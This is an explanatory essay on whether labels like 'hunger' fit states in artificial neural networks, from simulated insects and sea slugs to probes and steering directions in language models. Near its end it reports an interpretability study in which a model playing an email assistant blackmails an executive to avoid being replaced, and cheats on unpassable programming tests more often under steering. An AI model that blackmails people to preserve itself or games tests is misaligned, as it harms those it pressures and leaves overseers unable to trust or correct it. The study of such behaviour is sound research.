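# Can reading a simulated creature's neural network show that it is hungry?

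## What is being claimed when a simulated creature is called hungry?

A simulated agent is a creature that exists only in a computer program. It has a simulated body, simulated surroundings and a controller, the part of the program that chooses the body's next movement based on what its simulated senses detect. Researchers in artificial life, a field that builds lifelike systems to study them, often give their agents a store of energy that runs down over time and refills when they eat. When the store is low and the agent heads for food, an observer will probably say that it is hungry. It is less clear whether that is true. *Mappism* (Błądek, Komosinski and Miazga, 2019) groups this question with whether fish feel pain and whether viruses are alive, as cases where a loose everyday word has to describe a complicated underlying process.

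The energy store can be a single number. *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (2024) simulates up to 2,500 agents on a grid of 100 by 100 squares. Each agent starts life with 65 units of energy. The program subtracts 0.1 at every time step, and another 1.0 if the agent does anything other than idle. Eating a plant adds 20 units, up to a maximum of 200, and the agent dies when its energy falls below zero. An agent that acts at every step and finds no food therefore dies at its sixtieth step, and one plant would keep it alive for about eighteen more. An agent with at least 85 units can use 30 of them to produce an offspring, which receives a slightly altered copy of its parent's controller. The first controllers are random, but those that happen to keep their agents fed leave more copies, so food-seeking can develop without anyone programming it.

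### What is inside the controller

The controllers at issue here are artificial neural networks. They range in size from a few artificial neurons to the model of a fruit fly's brain that moves a virtual body in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). In its common form, an artificial neuron is a small piece of arithmetic. It takes in several numbers, from the senses or from other neurons, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the total through a function that squeezes it into a fixed range. With two inputs, the neuron's output (its activation) is

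a = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and σ always gives a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose x₁ is the agent's energy level, from 0 (empty) to 1 (full), and x₂ is the strength of the smell of food. Their weights are −4 and 2, and the constant is 1. With energy at 0.1 and smell at 0.5, the sum is −0.4 + 1 + 1 = 1.6, and the activation is about 0.83. If energy rises to 0.9 and smell stays the same, the sum falls to −1.6 and the activation to about 0.17. The activation therefore falls as energy rises, but it also depends on smell, so it does not measure energy alone.

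An activation pattern is the list of such numbers across the network at one moment. For a network of five neurons it might be (0.83, 0.10, 0.97, 0.42, 0.05). In a recurrent network, neurons also receive activations from the previous moment, so the pattern depends on what has happened to the agent as well as on what it senses now. Nothing in the list shows that the first number relates to food. Someone who opens the program finds numbers that change from step to step and a table of weights, and any claim that the agent is hungry has to be based on those.

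### Three claims under one word

The weakest thing a person might mean by "the agent is hungry" is that some internal state carries information about how much energy the agent has left, which can be called energy tracking. This is easy to achieve, because designers commonly feed the energy level into the network as an input, and the state need not affect the agent's behavior. If the weight on every connection leading out of the neuron above were set to zero, its activation would still rise as the energy store emptied, and an analyst could still estimate the energy level from it, but the neuron would have no effect on how the agent moved.

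Real networks raise the same problem in a less obvious form. In *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability*, Hayes (2026) trained agents to collect three resources and avoid three threats on a seven-by-seven grid, within forty steps and on a limited energy budget. Hayes then fitted probes, which are simple functions that predict a property from a network's internal numbers. The probes could distinguish a low-energy state from other states even after Hayes removed the explicit energy variables from their input, so information about energy had evidently spread through the rest of the agent's internal activity. Hayes notes that predicting something from an internal state does not by itself show that the state helps cause it. Testing that requires disturbing the mechanism and watching the behaviour, which Hayes also did.

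The middle claim, functional hunger, is that some internal state has the causes and effects that define hunger. Roughly, low energy causes the state, the state makes the agent seek and eat food, and eating ends it. What else the definition should include is debatable, and the answer affects which agents qualify. But any such definition concerns what the state does, so a neuron with no outgoing influence doesn't qualify, however well it tracks energy.

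The strongest claim is that the agent feels hunger, meaning that there is something it is like for the agent to be hungry. This goes beyond functional hunger, as a robot vacuum cleaner shows. It drives to its dock when its charge runs low and goes back to cleaning when the battery is full. On a thin enough definition of the role, it has a functional hunger for electricity, but hardly anyone concludes that it feels anything. The claim that a richer version of the role would bring feeling with it needs an argument, because the description of the role does not mention feeling. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* draws a similar but more general distinction between the concepts of intelligence and consciousness.

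### Names given in advance

Sometimes programmers write the word "hunger" into the program before the agent does anything. The best-known case is *Creatures*, a game released in 1996 in which players raise small two-legged animals. In their technical paper on the game, Grand, Cliff and Malhotra (1996) describe a network of about 1,000 neurons and 5,000 connections working alongside a simulated chemistry. Some of each creature's chemicals represent drives, including "the drive to reduce hunger", and a higher concentration means a stronger drive.

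Two reactions connect the drives to learning. Events in the world release substances that raise or lower particular drives. A drive raiser turns into more of the drive chemical plus a chemical called Punishment. A drive reducer combines with drive chemical already present, uses it up and produces Reward. The network picks actions in a layer of sixteen neurons, one for each thing the creature can do, such as activating the object in front of it or walking west. These neurons take their input from several hundred others that respond to combinations of up to four signals, which can include the drives. Reward strengthens the recently used excitatory connections, which pushed towards the action just taken, while Punishment strengthens the inhibitory ones.

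When a creature with a high level of the hunger chemical eats, the food releases a reducer, which reacts with that chemical to produce Reward. The Reward strengthens the connections that led from this situation to eating. If the creature eats when it is full, the reducer has little hunger chemical to react with, so little Reward follows. Any drive that eating happens to raise may then make Punishment outweigh Reward. Creatures thus learn, in the paper's words, "to eat when hungry but not when full".

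The programmers gave the chemical they named hunger a mechanism that does a fair part of what people expect hunger to do. The name alone doesn't guarantee that the chemical tracks the creature's energy. A chemical in the game is just a number from 0 to 255 with a concentration attached. It has no properties of its own, and genes specify every reaction it can enter. The creatures do have a metabolism, in which starch becomes glucose, glucose can be stored as glycogen, and burning glucose yields energy, but these chemicals are separate from the one that stands for hunger. The hunger chemical tracks stored energy only to the extent that the creature's genes and surroundings connect the two. Those genes mutate from one generation to the next, so a descendant could have a chemical that is still labelled hunger but no longer tracks its energy reserves.

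Grand and colleagues mention creatures cooperating over a ball and chasing one another out of "unrequited love", but they caution that it is very hard to tell how much of this is genuine and how much comes from the observer's tendency to see human traits in animals and machines.

### Names given afterwards

In other cases no part of the network is named in advance, and an analyst attaches the label after watching the network run. In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada used a physical robot 55 millimetres across but simulated its battery, so that the experiment would take days instead of years. A full charge lasted fifty steps, about twenty seconds. The battery recharged instantly when the robot reached a black patch in one corner of the arena, under a small tower of lamps. The controller had five hidden neurons between the sensors and the motors,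 and one of its inputs was the battery level.

The researchers bred controllers over 240 generations, scoring each robot on how fast its wheels turned and how well it kept clear of the walls. The charger was not part of the score, and a robot earned nothing while standing on it. But a robot that recharged could keep moving longer and collect more points. The best robot of the last generation stayed away from the charger's corner while its charge was high and returned with about a tenth of its charge left.

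Floreano and Mondada then recorded the hidden neurons. One of them, v_h4, kept a steady low activation for most of a run, apart from brief changes after the robot turned at a wall. When the battery reached a critical level, the activation rose until the robot reached the charger. They concluded that the neuron monitored the battery and helped plan the path to the charger. They also took single readings with the robot placed at many points in the arena. In these readings, v_h4's activations formed a map of the arena that changed with the direction the robot faced, and the values were much the same whether the battery was full or nearly empty. Someone with only these readings would have had little reason to connect v_h4 with energy.

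An analyst can test a label such as "hungry" by intervening, which means changing the internal state by hand. In *Emergence of Internal State-Modulated Swarming in Multi-Agent Patch Foraging System*, Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven (2025) evolved simulated foragers, scoring them only on how much resource they held at the end. When the food patches were removed, the foragers drew together, and they drew closer when their reserves were low. This may be a way of looking for food, since a neighbour can be a sign that food is nearby. Some hidden states in the evolved network varied with the forager's reserves. In test runs with two foragers, fixing those states at values associated with low reserves brought the pair together sooner. This is evidence that the states affect behaviour as well as track energy, but it does not show that they play the full role of hunger, which would also include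 finding food, eating it and stopping.

An interpretation map is a rule that assigns a description to each state of a network, or to each range of states. Błądek and colleagues define one for simulated creatures in general. It maps the activations of all the neurons to a short list of terms such as "SU_Hungry" and "SU_FoodNearby", where SU stands for "simulated universe". The map loses information because many different activation patterns can fall under one term. SU_Hungry is a term that the agents might use for one of their own states if they had a language. Błądek and colleagues use the prefix to warn that the term does not correspond directly to human hunger, or to whatever a human researcher would call the activity that accompanies foraging.

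### Functionalism, discovery and projection

The middle claim takes its form from functionalism, the view that a mental state's causal role makes it the kind of state it is, regardless of what material fills that role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) uses an admittedly simple account of pain as an example. Pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be rid of the state, anxiety and, unless some stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. On this account, anything with a state in that role is in pain, whether the state is one of nerve cells or of silicon. A functionalist would define hunger the same way, by what causes it, how it affects other states and what it makes the creature do. This definition does not by itself exclude simulated agents.

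Two people can agree on every number in a simulation and still disagree about what kind of claim "it is hungry" is. One may take it as a discovery, meaning that the agent either was or was not hungry before anyone looked at its network, and an observer can be wrong about it. The other may think the observer projects hunger onto the agent. On this view, the program contains activations and movements, "hungry" is one convenient way of sorting them, and an observer who sorted them differently would not have missed a fact.

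The answer may differ among the three claims. Whether a creature tracks its energy seems to be a matter of measurement, but the two readings differ sharply on felt hunger. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* assumes that there is a fact about whether something is conscious, and that social or linguistic agreement does not settle it. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering argues instead that emotions are concepts people attribute to physical systems, much as they apply "good" and "bad" to actions.

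The origin of the label "hunger" does not settle whether hunger is discovered in a creature or projected onto it. The makers of *Creatures* chose the word first, but anyone can check whether the mechanism under it works as they describe. Floreano and Mondada found a neuron that nobody had designed to watch the battery, but they supplied the description of it as a monitor. If one analyst calls the rise in v_h4 hunger, another calls it the start of a homing routine, and each denies the other's description, then something about the robot could show that one of them is wrong if hunger is there to be discovered, whereas if it is a projection, they agree on the facts and only prefer different words.

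## How do researchers get from activations to the label "hunger"?

An animal may seize a piece of food on one occasion and ignore an identical piece on another. It senses the same thing both times, so behavioural scientists suppose that some internal state, such as hunger, changes its response. But as Beer and Chiel (1989) point out in *Neural Implementation of Motivated Behavior*, theorists infer these states from the behaviour the states are meant to explain. To see what such a state might be in a nervous system, Beer and Chiel built a simulated insect whose neurons they could record at will.

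### The insect and its feeding circuit

The insect has six legs, a mouth that opens and closes, and two antennae, with touch and chemical sensors on the mouth and antennae. Its energy store runs down at a fixed rate, and the program removes the insect if the store reaches zero. Circular patches of food give off an odour, which is stronger for larger patches and fades with the square of the distance. The insect gains a fixed amount of energy each time its mouth closes over a patch. Beer, Chiel and Sterling (1990), in *A Biological Perspective on Autonomous Agent Design*, describe the whole animal, which has 78 neurons and 156 connections and can also walk, wander and follow walls.

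The neurons are a little closer to biology than the sigmoid neuron described earlier. Each adds up its inputs over time and does not fire below a threshold. Above the threshold, its firing rate rises linearly to a maximum. Some neurons fire without any input. A neuron can also switch the connection between two others on and off, or change the strength of that connection.

Finding food depends on a chain of three neurons. The first is an energy sensor, which is most active when the insect's energy store is full. It inhibits the second, the feeding arousal neuron, which would otherwise fire by itself. As energy falls, the inhibition weakens and arousal rises until it is high enough to fire the third, the search command neuron. Meanwhile, the antennae pick up odours, and other neurons compare the left side with the right. The search command neuron switches on the connections, normally off, through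 which this difference turns the insect towards the stronger smell. So when a full insect and a depleted one smell the same patch of food, only the depleted one turns towards it.

A second circuit handles eating. When the mouth's touch and chemical sensors both respond and arousal is high enough, a command neuron starts a pacemaker, whose rhythmic bursts open and close the mouth. The circuit needs both signals because the insect would start biting before it reached the patch if it relied on the chemical signal alone, and would bite things that aren't food if it relied on touch alone. This command neuron has a lower threshold than the search command neuron, so an insect that isn't aroused enough to look for food can still eat if food turns up at its mouth.

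Biting then raises arousal further, because the neuron that moves the mouth excites the arousal neuron. Arousal strengthens the drive to the pacemaker, so the bites come faster and arousal climbs to its maximum. As the energy store refills, the energy sensor's activity rises, which inhibits arousal directly and weakens the connection through which biting increases it. Arousal then drops, and the insect stops eating.

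### What the insect did

Beer and Chiel placed food at the mouths of insects with different amounts of energy and timed the gaps between bites. They could not get an insect to bite if its energy was above about 80% of capacity. Below that level, it began to eat. The gaps between bites shortened to a minimum as arousal built up, then lengthened as the insect filled up. The fuller an insect was at the start, the more slowly its arousal grew, and one that started at 75% never reached full arousal.

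Every insect that started biting continued until its energy store was about 99% full, however much it held at the start. An insect at 90% therefore ignores food if it has not been eating, but keeps eating if it has already started a meal. Researchers think a similar effect divides feeding into separate meals, instead of continuous grazing, in many animals. The gaps between bites also shorten and then lengthen in *Aplysia*, the sea slug whose feeding circuit was a model for the insect's.

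To decide whether this amounted to motivated behaviour, Beer and Chiel used six marks that the neuroscientist Irving Kupfermann had set out in 1974.

| Kupfermann's mark | What it means | Did the insect show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping and sequencing | Separate actions occur in an organised order | Yes: it approaches food, then bites |
| Goal-directedness | The sequence makes sense only in relation to an internal goal | Yes, according to Beer and Chiel |
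| Spontaneity | The behaviour can occur with no stimulus to trigger it | No |
| Changes in responsiveness | The same stimulus has different effects as the internal state changes | Yes: a full insect walks over food |
| Persistence | The behaviour outlasts the stimulus that started it | Yes: feeding movements continue after food is removed |
| Associative learning | The animal learns which things go together | No |

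Beer and Chiel say that motivated behaviours generally show some subset of the six marks, so four are enough on their account. The insect still differs from the slug on the two marks it lacks. Brembs (2003), in *Operant Reward Learning in Aplysia*, notes that slugs searching for food take random bites even without an external trigger, and recommends their feeding behaviour for studying reward learning. The insect cannot learn at all, because Beer and colleagues wanted a working nervous system first and left out every form of plasticity. The creatures in the game *Creatures*, which learn when eating brings a reward, do better on this mark.

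The case for goal-directedness is less secure than the table suggests. In one run that Beer and colleagues describe, an insect low on energy heads for a patch of food, hits a wall and follows it, then loses the wall and wanders out of range of the smell. It later meets another wall, follows that until it picks up the smell again, then reaches the food and eats. An observer would naturally say that it was trying to get to the food. Beer and Chiel speak of a goal because outside stimuli are not enough to account for such behaviour. An explanation therefore has to include an internal state, but that state need not be a goal. Someone who knows the wiring can explain the whole run by low energy, steering by smell and wall following.

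### Why no single neuron is the hunger neuron

All six marks describe behaviour, so they do not show where in the network hunger might be. The obvious candidates are the energy sensor and the feeding arousal neuron. Beer and Chiel plotted the sensor's activity on the horizontal axis and arousal on the vertical.

A full insect starts at the bottom right of the plot, with the sensor at its maximum and arousal at zero. As its energy runs down, it moves left along the bottom until the sensor's signal is too weak to silence the arousal neuron. It then moves in a straight line toward the upper left, and without food it stays on that line until its energy is gone. Food at the mouth moves it off the line. Arousal first rises in a series of bumps, one for each bite, and then falls as the insect fills up. The shape of the curve depends on how much energy the insect had when it began. Beer and Chiel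 concluded that even in this simple creature "there is no single neural correlate" to hunger, which results from the interaction of the two neurons.

A worked example shows why one neuron is not enough. The formula and all the numbers in it are invented, and only the general shape comes from the circuit. Let E be the energy sensor's reading, from 0 to 1, and let B be how vigorously the insect has been biting, also from 0 to 1. Arousal is

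A = 0.9 − E + 3(1 − E)B,

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. The 0.9 − E stands for the weakening inhibition as energy falls. The last term is the boost from biting, which shrinks as the store fills. Suppose that an insect bites food at its mouth when A is above 0.1 and goes looking for food when A is above 0.4.

A fasting insect with E = 0.40 and B = 0 has the same arousal, 0.50, as a feeding insect with E = 0.85 and B = 1, whose arousal is 0.05 + 0.45. After a few bites, the fasting insect might reach E = 0.42 and B = 0.2, which raises its arousal to about 0.83, so it bites faster. The feeding insect might reach E = 0.87 with B still at 1, which lowers its arousal to 0.42, so it slows down. If someone takes the food away at the start and waits for the effect of biting to fade, the fasting insect still has an arousal of 0.50 and goes looking for food. The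 feeding insect's arousal drops to 0.05, and it will not bite even when food touches its mouth.

Energy alone doesn't show whether the insect is hungry either. At E = 0.85, an insect in mid-meal keeps eating, while one that has not been eating has an arousal of 0.05 and ignores the same food. An interpretation map therefore has to use both neurons to label a state "hungry". Whoever makes the map also has to decide borderline cases, because the wiring doesn't determine them. For example, a resting insect with E = 0.70 has an arousal of 0.20, so it will eat food put in its mouth but won't go looking for it.

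### Record, correlate, intervene, look for errors

Researchers use the same procedure to arrive at most labels of this kind, in both simulations and animals. They record the network's activity, look for correlations with energy, food and behaviour, change the activity to see what happens, and look for cases in which the internal state doesn't match the world.

Recording is easy in a simulation because the program can print every activation at every step. It is harder in animals, which is one reason researchers work on slugs, whose neurons are few and large. In either case, a recording only becomes evidence about hunger once a researcher compares it with something else. In work on the pond snail *Lymnaea*, researchers removed the brains of hungry and well-fed snails and recorded the neurons that would normally drive the mouth. According to *Distributed network organization underlying feeding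 behavior in the mollusk Lymnaea*, the brains of hungry snails were more likely to produce rapid bouts of feeding activity. No food was present and the brains had no mouth to move, so the difference must lie within the brain.

Correlations can mislead when the recordings cover too few situations. If researchers recorded Beer and Chiel's insect only while it was fasting, they would find that once arousal began to rise, it rose in a straight line as energy fell, so it would look like a perfect gauge of the energy deficit. In the invented example, they would then see an arousal of 0.50 in the feeding insect and conclude that its energy store was 40% full, when it was 85% full.

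Destroying or stimulating a neuron can show which parts of a behaviour it affects. *Studies of Behavioral State in Aplysia* (Kupfermann, Teyke and colleagues, 1991) reviews experiments that destroyed a pair of neurons called the metacerebral cells. Afterwards the slugs took longer to start biting and left longer gaps between bites, but they still raised their heads into the feeding posture, and the gaps between swallows did not change. Another neuron, C-PR, has much wider effects. When researchers stimulated it for five seconds, neurons involved in posture, biting, defence and circulation all responded. At natural firing rates, it made the biting neurons easier to excite without setting off a bite. Kupfermann and colleagues suggest that C-PR both lifts the head and brings about a general state that prepares the animal to feed. That state is closer to what people mean by hunger than the metacerebral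 cells' effect on biting.

Researchers still use this approach on the slug. In *A brain-gut excitatory peptide/CCHamide homolog regulates satiation and motivational state transitions*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026) located a small signalling molecule in the slug's brain and gut and found that it made slugs eat less. In isolated nervous tissue, the molecule switched activity from the pattern for taking food in to the pattern for pushing it out. They traced part of the effect to particular neurons in the feeding circuit, so the label "satiation signal" is supported by a mechanism as well as a correlation.

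Researchers can look for errors by giving an animal the internal signs of a meal without the meal. Miller, Marcovich and Susswein (2012), in *Variables Controlling Entry into and Exit from the Steady-State*, kept slugs without food for three days and then injected their guts with 2.5 grams of non-nutritive gel, about the weight of a normal first meal. Ten minutes later they offered the slugs seaweed. The slugs responded well at first but spent much less time feeding over the next four hours than slugs without the gel, so whatever inhibited their feeding had responded to bulk.

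### Harding's three conditions

These steps would have to establish that the activations represent hunger. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three conditions for part of a network to represent a property of its input. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform some task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these as building blocks that many philosophical theories share, and does not claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

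Harding wrote about language models, but the conditions also apply to the insect's energy sensor. The sensor's activity rises and falls with the energy store, so it meets the information condition. This is a weak requirement. As *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes, tree rings carry information about a tree's age without needing a mind or nervous system.

Harding tests whether a network uses its information about a property by removing that information while leaving the rest as intact as possible. If the system then does worse at its task, in a way that fits the missing property, it was using the information. For the insect, fixing the energy sensor at a middle value would be a better test than silencing it. A silent sensor has the same effect as an empty store, so the insect would act as if it were starving and keep eating. In the invented example, a sensor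 stuck at 0.60 gives a resting arousal of 0.30. The insect would never go looking for food, however empty its store, and it would never stop biting if food reached its mouth. We would expect this failure if the circuit uses the sensor to match feeding to energy. If the insect starved because its legs had stopped working, that would not be evidence about the sensor.

To illustrate misrepresentation, suppose someone forces a starving insect's energy sensor to read "full". Beer and Chiel did not report this experiment, but the result follows from the wiring. The sensor keeps the arousal neuron silent, the search command neuron never fires, and the insect walks past food until its energy runs out. In the invented numbers, the store is at 0.05, the sensor reads 1 and arousal is 0. Harding's test is to correct the internal state and see whether performance improves. With the sensor back at 0.05,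 arousal rises to 0.85 and the insect looks for food. By this test, the forced reading misrepresented the insect's energy. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example with the same structure, in which a simple circuit gives the wrong answer when a variable that stands for "these two faces match" is forced to the wrong value.

The weak point is the inference that the sensor was wrong because the insect did badly. One could argue that the sensor represents only the signal it receives, and so was right about that signal even when an experimenter had tampered with it. The slugs with gel in their guts raise the same problem outside a simulation. If the inhibitory signal represents nourishment, the gel caused an error, but if it represents a full gut, the signal was correct, though unhelpful. Geiger and colleagues see a general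 version of this problem. When a network makes an occasional mistake, there is always a more complicated description on which it does exactly what it is supposed to do. Calling the output a mistake therefore requires a reason to prefer the simpler description, even though the network fits it less well.

For Harding, the reason to count a state as an error comes from the task, which determines which outcomes are better or worse. A language model gets its task from training. The simulated insect was neither trained nor evolved, so its task has to come from what its designers wanted or from the fact that an insect without energy disappears from the simulation. In either case, a sensor that reads "full" in a starving insect would be wrong. But a critic who thinks observers project hunger onto simulated creatures could reply that observers project the task too.

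*Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes two parts of this account. It drops the misrepresentation condition, arguing that a test for representation doesn't need it because representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. It also objects to tying representation to a particular task, because this makes claims about what a network represents less general. For the insect, researchers would have to ask separately whether the sensor represents energy when the task is finding food and when the task is ending a meal, although the same neuron does the same thing in both cases.

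*The Presupposition Problem* has a stricter standard for use, which requires the system's operations to be sensitive to what a state is about. It is hard to see how the energy sensor could meet this standard, because the arousal neuron responds to the amount of inhibition it receives and would respond the same way if the sensor were connected to a thermometer. On Harding's account, the sensor does represent energy. This is more than tracking energy, because the circuit must also use the information. It is still less than functional hunger, because Beer and Chiel identified hunger with the interaction between two neurons, and the sensor is only one of them.

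### Neurons that had names before anyone studied them

Beer and Chiel built a feeding arousal neuron into their simulated insect and named it, using the sea slug *Aplysia* as their guide. Both the loop that builds up arousal and the mechanism that ends a meal follow proposals about the slug's nervous system. The odour-steering circuit only loosely follows circuits proposed for various animals, and Beer and colleagues admit that some other parts are ad hoc. They also adjusted the biologically inspired parts by trial and error, in a nervous system with more than 500 parameters.

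The insect therefore gives no evidence that a network would develop this kind of organisation by itself, or that an analyst who started with unlabelled numbers would find it. Its match with Kupfermann's marks is also less impressive than it would be in a network that nobody had designed, because a feedback loop that keeps arousal up was likely to produce persistence. The design also follows the slug only partly. In the insect, a sensor of stored energy ends the meal, while in slugs that feed from time to time, it is mainly the stretching of the gut. Miller and colleagues found that extra glucose alone did not make hungry slugs eat less, though it strengthened the effect of a full gut. Kupfermann and colleagues explain that "hunger" names a collection of internal variables that regulate feeding in higher animals, and that they apply the term to the slug *Aplysia* by analogy.

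The causal findings do not depend on where the names came from. If every neuron were renamed, the energy sensor would still inhibit the arousal neuron and the insect would behave the same way. The names did not decide the result either. A neuron labelled "feeding arousal" was an obvious candidate for the seat of hunger, but Beer and Chiel rejected the idea that any one neuron filled that role because of their own measurements.

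Another neuron in the same insect shows that a designer's label can mislead. The insect's designers called it the locomotion command neuron and connected it to the pacemakers that drive the six legs. When they cut all six connections while the insect was walking, it kept walking as before. When they cut them before it started, it needed well over a dozen steps to coordinate its legs, while an intact insect usually needed one. The neuron helped the insect settle quickly into a steady walk, but signals from the legs could coordinate them without it. Nobody could have learned this from the neuron's name or from a recording of it firing while the insect walked.

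## Do the labels hold up in networks that nobody designed by hand?

When a network gets its weights from training, no designer has placed a feeding arousal neuron in it, so anyone who wants to call some state "hunger" has to find that state among thousands or millions of unlabelled numbers. Researchers have good tools for this kind of search and have used them most thoroughly on language models, where they can locate representations of human emotions and change what the model does by altering them. Far fewer studies have looked inside trained agents that eat.

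### How to make a probe and a steering direction

Suppose a team has trained a simulated agent and wants to know whether its network carries information about low energy. They run the agent through many situations and record its activation pattern at each moment, along with its true energy level, which the simulation supplies. They label each pattern "low" or "full" and fit a probe to the labelled patterns. A common kind of probe has the same form as a single artificial neuron, with the network's activations as its inputs:

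p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b).

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations, and p is the estimated probability that energy is low. A fitting procedure adjusts the weights until p is close to 1 for the low patterns and close to 0 for the full ones. The team then tests the probe on patterns not used in the fitting. If it does well, the activations contain information about energy, though the network may not use it. The more flexible the probe, the less its success shows about the network.

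A steering direction takes less work to find. The team subtracts the average full pattern from the average low one. In an invented network of three neurons, the low patterns might average (0.8, 0.3, 0.5) and the full ones (0.2, 0.5, 0.5), so the direction is (0.6, −0.2, 0). Adding it to a well-fed agent's pattern of (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) gives (0.8, 0.3, 0.9). The third neuron, which may carry something unrelated, such as the distance to a wall, keeps its value. If the well-fed agent then looks for food, the direction affects food-seeking. Researchers usually multiply the direction by a chosen strength before adding it, and a negative strength shifts the pattern the opposite way.

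The same direction can also serve as a probe. Multiplying each activation by the matching number in the direction and adding the results gives 0.42 for the average low pattern and 0.02 for the average full one. A new pattern that scores 0.36 therefore suggests low energy. Both tools can mislead if the two sets of patterns differ in something besides energy. For example, if the agent was always far from food when its energy was low, the direction will mix energy with distance.

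### Emotion directions in Claude

A language model is a network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It processes each token in a series of layers, passing a long list of activations from one layer to the next. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model at the time, made by their employer, Anthropic.

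They started with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, with a character who felt that emotion. The instructions banned the word itself and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue and setting. They then recorded the activations about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers as it processed the stories. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral dialogues, which left one direction per word.

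The directions responded to the meaning of a text as well as its wording. In one test, a user reports taking Tylenol for back pain, and only the number of milligrams changes. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" direction became more active and "calm" less. Another test ranked 64 activities by the model's preferences in pairwise comparisons. Activities that activated the "blissful" direction more strongly tended to rank higher (correlation 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" more strongly tended to rank lower (−0.74). Steering with "blissful" while the model read an activity raised that activity's ranking, and steering with "hostile" lowered it.

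Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the directions affect more consequential choices by having the model act as Alex, an email assistant at a simulated company. The emails show that another AI system will soon replace Alex and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. The researchers used an early snapshot of the model because the final version was too likely to recognise the scenario as a test. Without steering, the model tried to blackmail the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" direction at a strength of 0.05, or 5% of the typical size of the activations, raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting "calm" at the same strength raised it to 66%. Adding "calm" or subtracting "desperate" lowered it to 0%.

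Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both made blackmail rarer, so the effect is not simply one of good or bad mood. On programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, raising the steering strength for "desperate" from −0.1 to +0.1 increased the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. In one steered run that ended in cheating, the model's reasoning showed no clear sign of desperation.

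Sofroniew and colleagues call these results "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on people under the influence of an emotion and that arise from internal representations of emotion concepts. They say that this does not imply subjective experience, and they leave open whether machines can have it. Their sense of "functional" is weaker than the one in "functional hunger". The study shows that the directions respond to fitting situations and influence behaviour in fitting ways, which is only part of a full causal role.

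Persistence seems to be missing. The directions mostly follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words, so a sad story told by a cheerful assistant activates "sad" while the story lasts. Sofroniew and colleagues also searched for a more lasting state by fitting a probe to dialogues in which a character expressed an emotion, hid it or talked about something else. The probe chose the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of new dialogues, depending on the type, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages had little emotional content. They suspect that the probe had picked up quirks of the dialogues it was fitted to.

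### Is a represented emotion an emotion?

Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that the study found concepts of emotions, not emotions. In their view, an emotion must interpret a situation flexibly and then reorganise how the system processes everything else. This doesn't require a body, a face or conscious feeling, and they accept that even a crowd can be afraid if the threat narrows the group's attention and speeds up its decisions. In people, fear changes what they notice, how fast they decide and what they remember for a whole episode. In Claude, they argue, an emotion direction alters the output just as any other feature of the context does, and each pass through the network has the same fixed structure.

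They also suspect that the directions are too uniform to be emotions. A review of hundreds of brain-imaging studies found no consistent, specific pattern of regional activity for each emotion, so they think a single stable fear direction looks more like the meaning of the word "fear" than like fear itself. This objection is weaker than it seems, because averaging activations over 1,200 stories produces a single direction however much the activations vary from story to story.

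The objection about reorganisation is harder to answer. Steering did change the model's reasoning and choices, but so would giving it a different email. Sofroniew and colleagues did not measure whether steering with "desperate" changed which parts of the emails the model drew on, which would be closer to the evidence Goldenberg and Gross want. Such a change is possible even in a network with a fixed structure, because in models of this type the activations determine how much attention goes to each earlier token. Sofroniew and colleagues also question whether persistence is a fair test, since a language model can draw on the earlier text at any point and doesn't have to keep a state going as a brain does.

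Another worry is that such directions detect emotion words rather than emotional situations. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, tested this in six smaller models with 96 short scenes that contain no emotion words. In one, a woman sits at a table set for two, across from a man's photo and a small urn. Probes distinguished the emotional scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly in all six models. To check that the probes weren't detecting vivid writing, Keeman wrote 24 neutral scenes with as much sensory detail, and a probe classified none of them as emotional. When identifying which of eight emotions a scene conveyed, probes did worse than on texts with emotion words, by about 1% in the largest models and up to 7% in the smallest.

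Keeman concludes that models detect the presence of emotion separately from identifying which emotion it is. The probe results fit this, but a further experiment is harder to interpret. Keeman copied activations from a text with emotion words into a model that was processing a scene without them. The copying succeeded in all 17 pairs where the text and the scene conveyed different emotions, and Keeman takes this to mean that only a general signal of emotional importance carried over. But the paper describes success as the model's answer moving towards the emotion of the source text, and by that definition the specific emotion carried over too.

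Keeman's results and the ban on emotion words in the stories used to make Claude's directions both make it less likely that the directions only detect words. But neither shows whose emotion a direction represents. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, points out that when a model represents fear, the fear may belong to someone in a story, the user or a role the model is playing. In the blackmail scenario, for example, the "desperate" direction first became active when the model read an email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep the affair quiet. It became active again when the model, as Alex, planned the blackmail.

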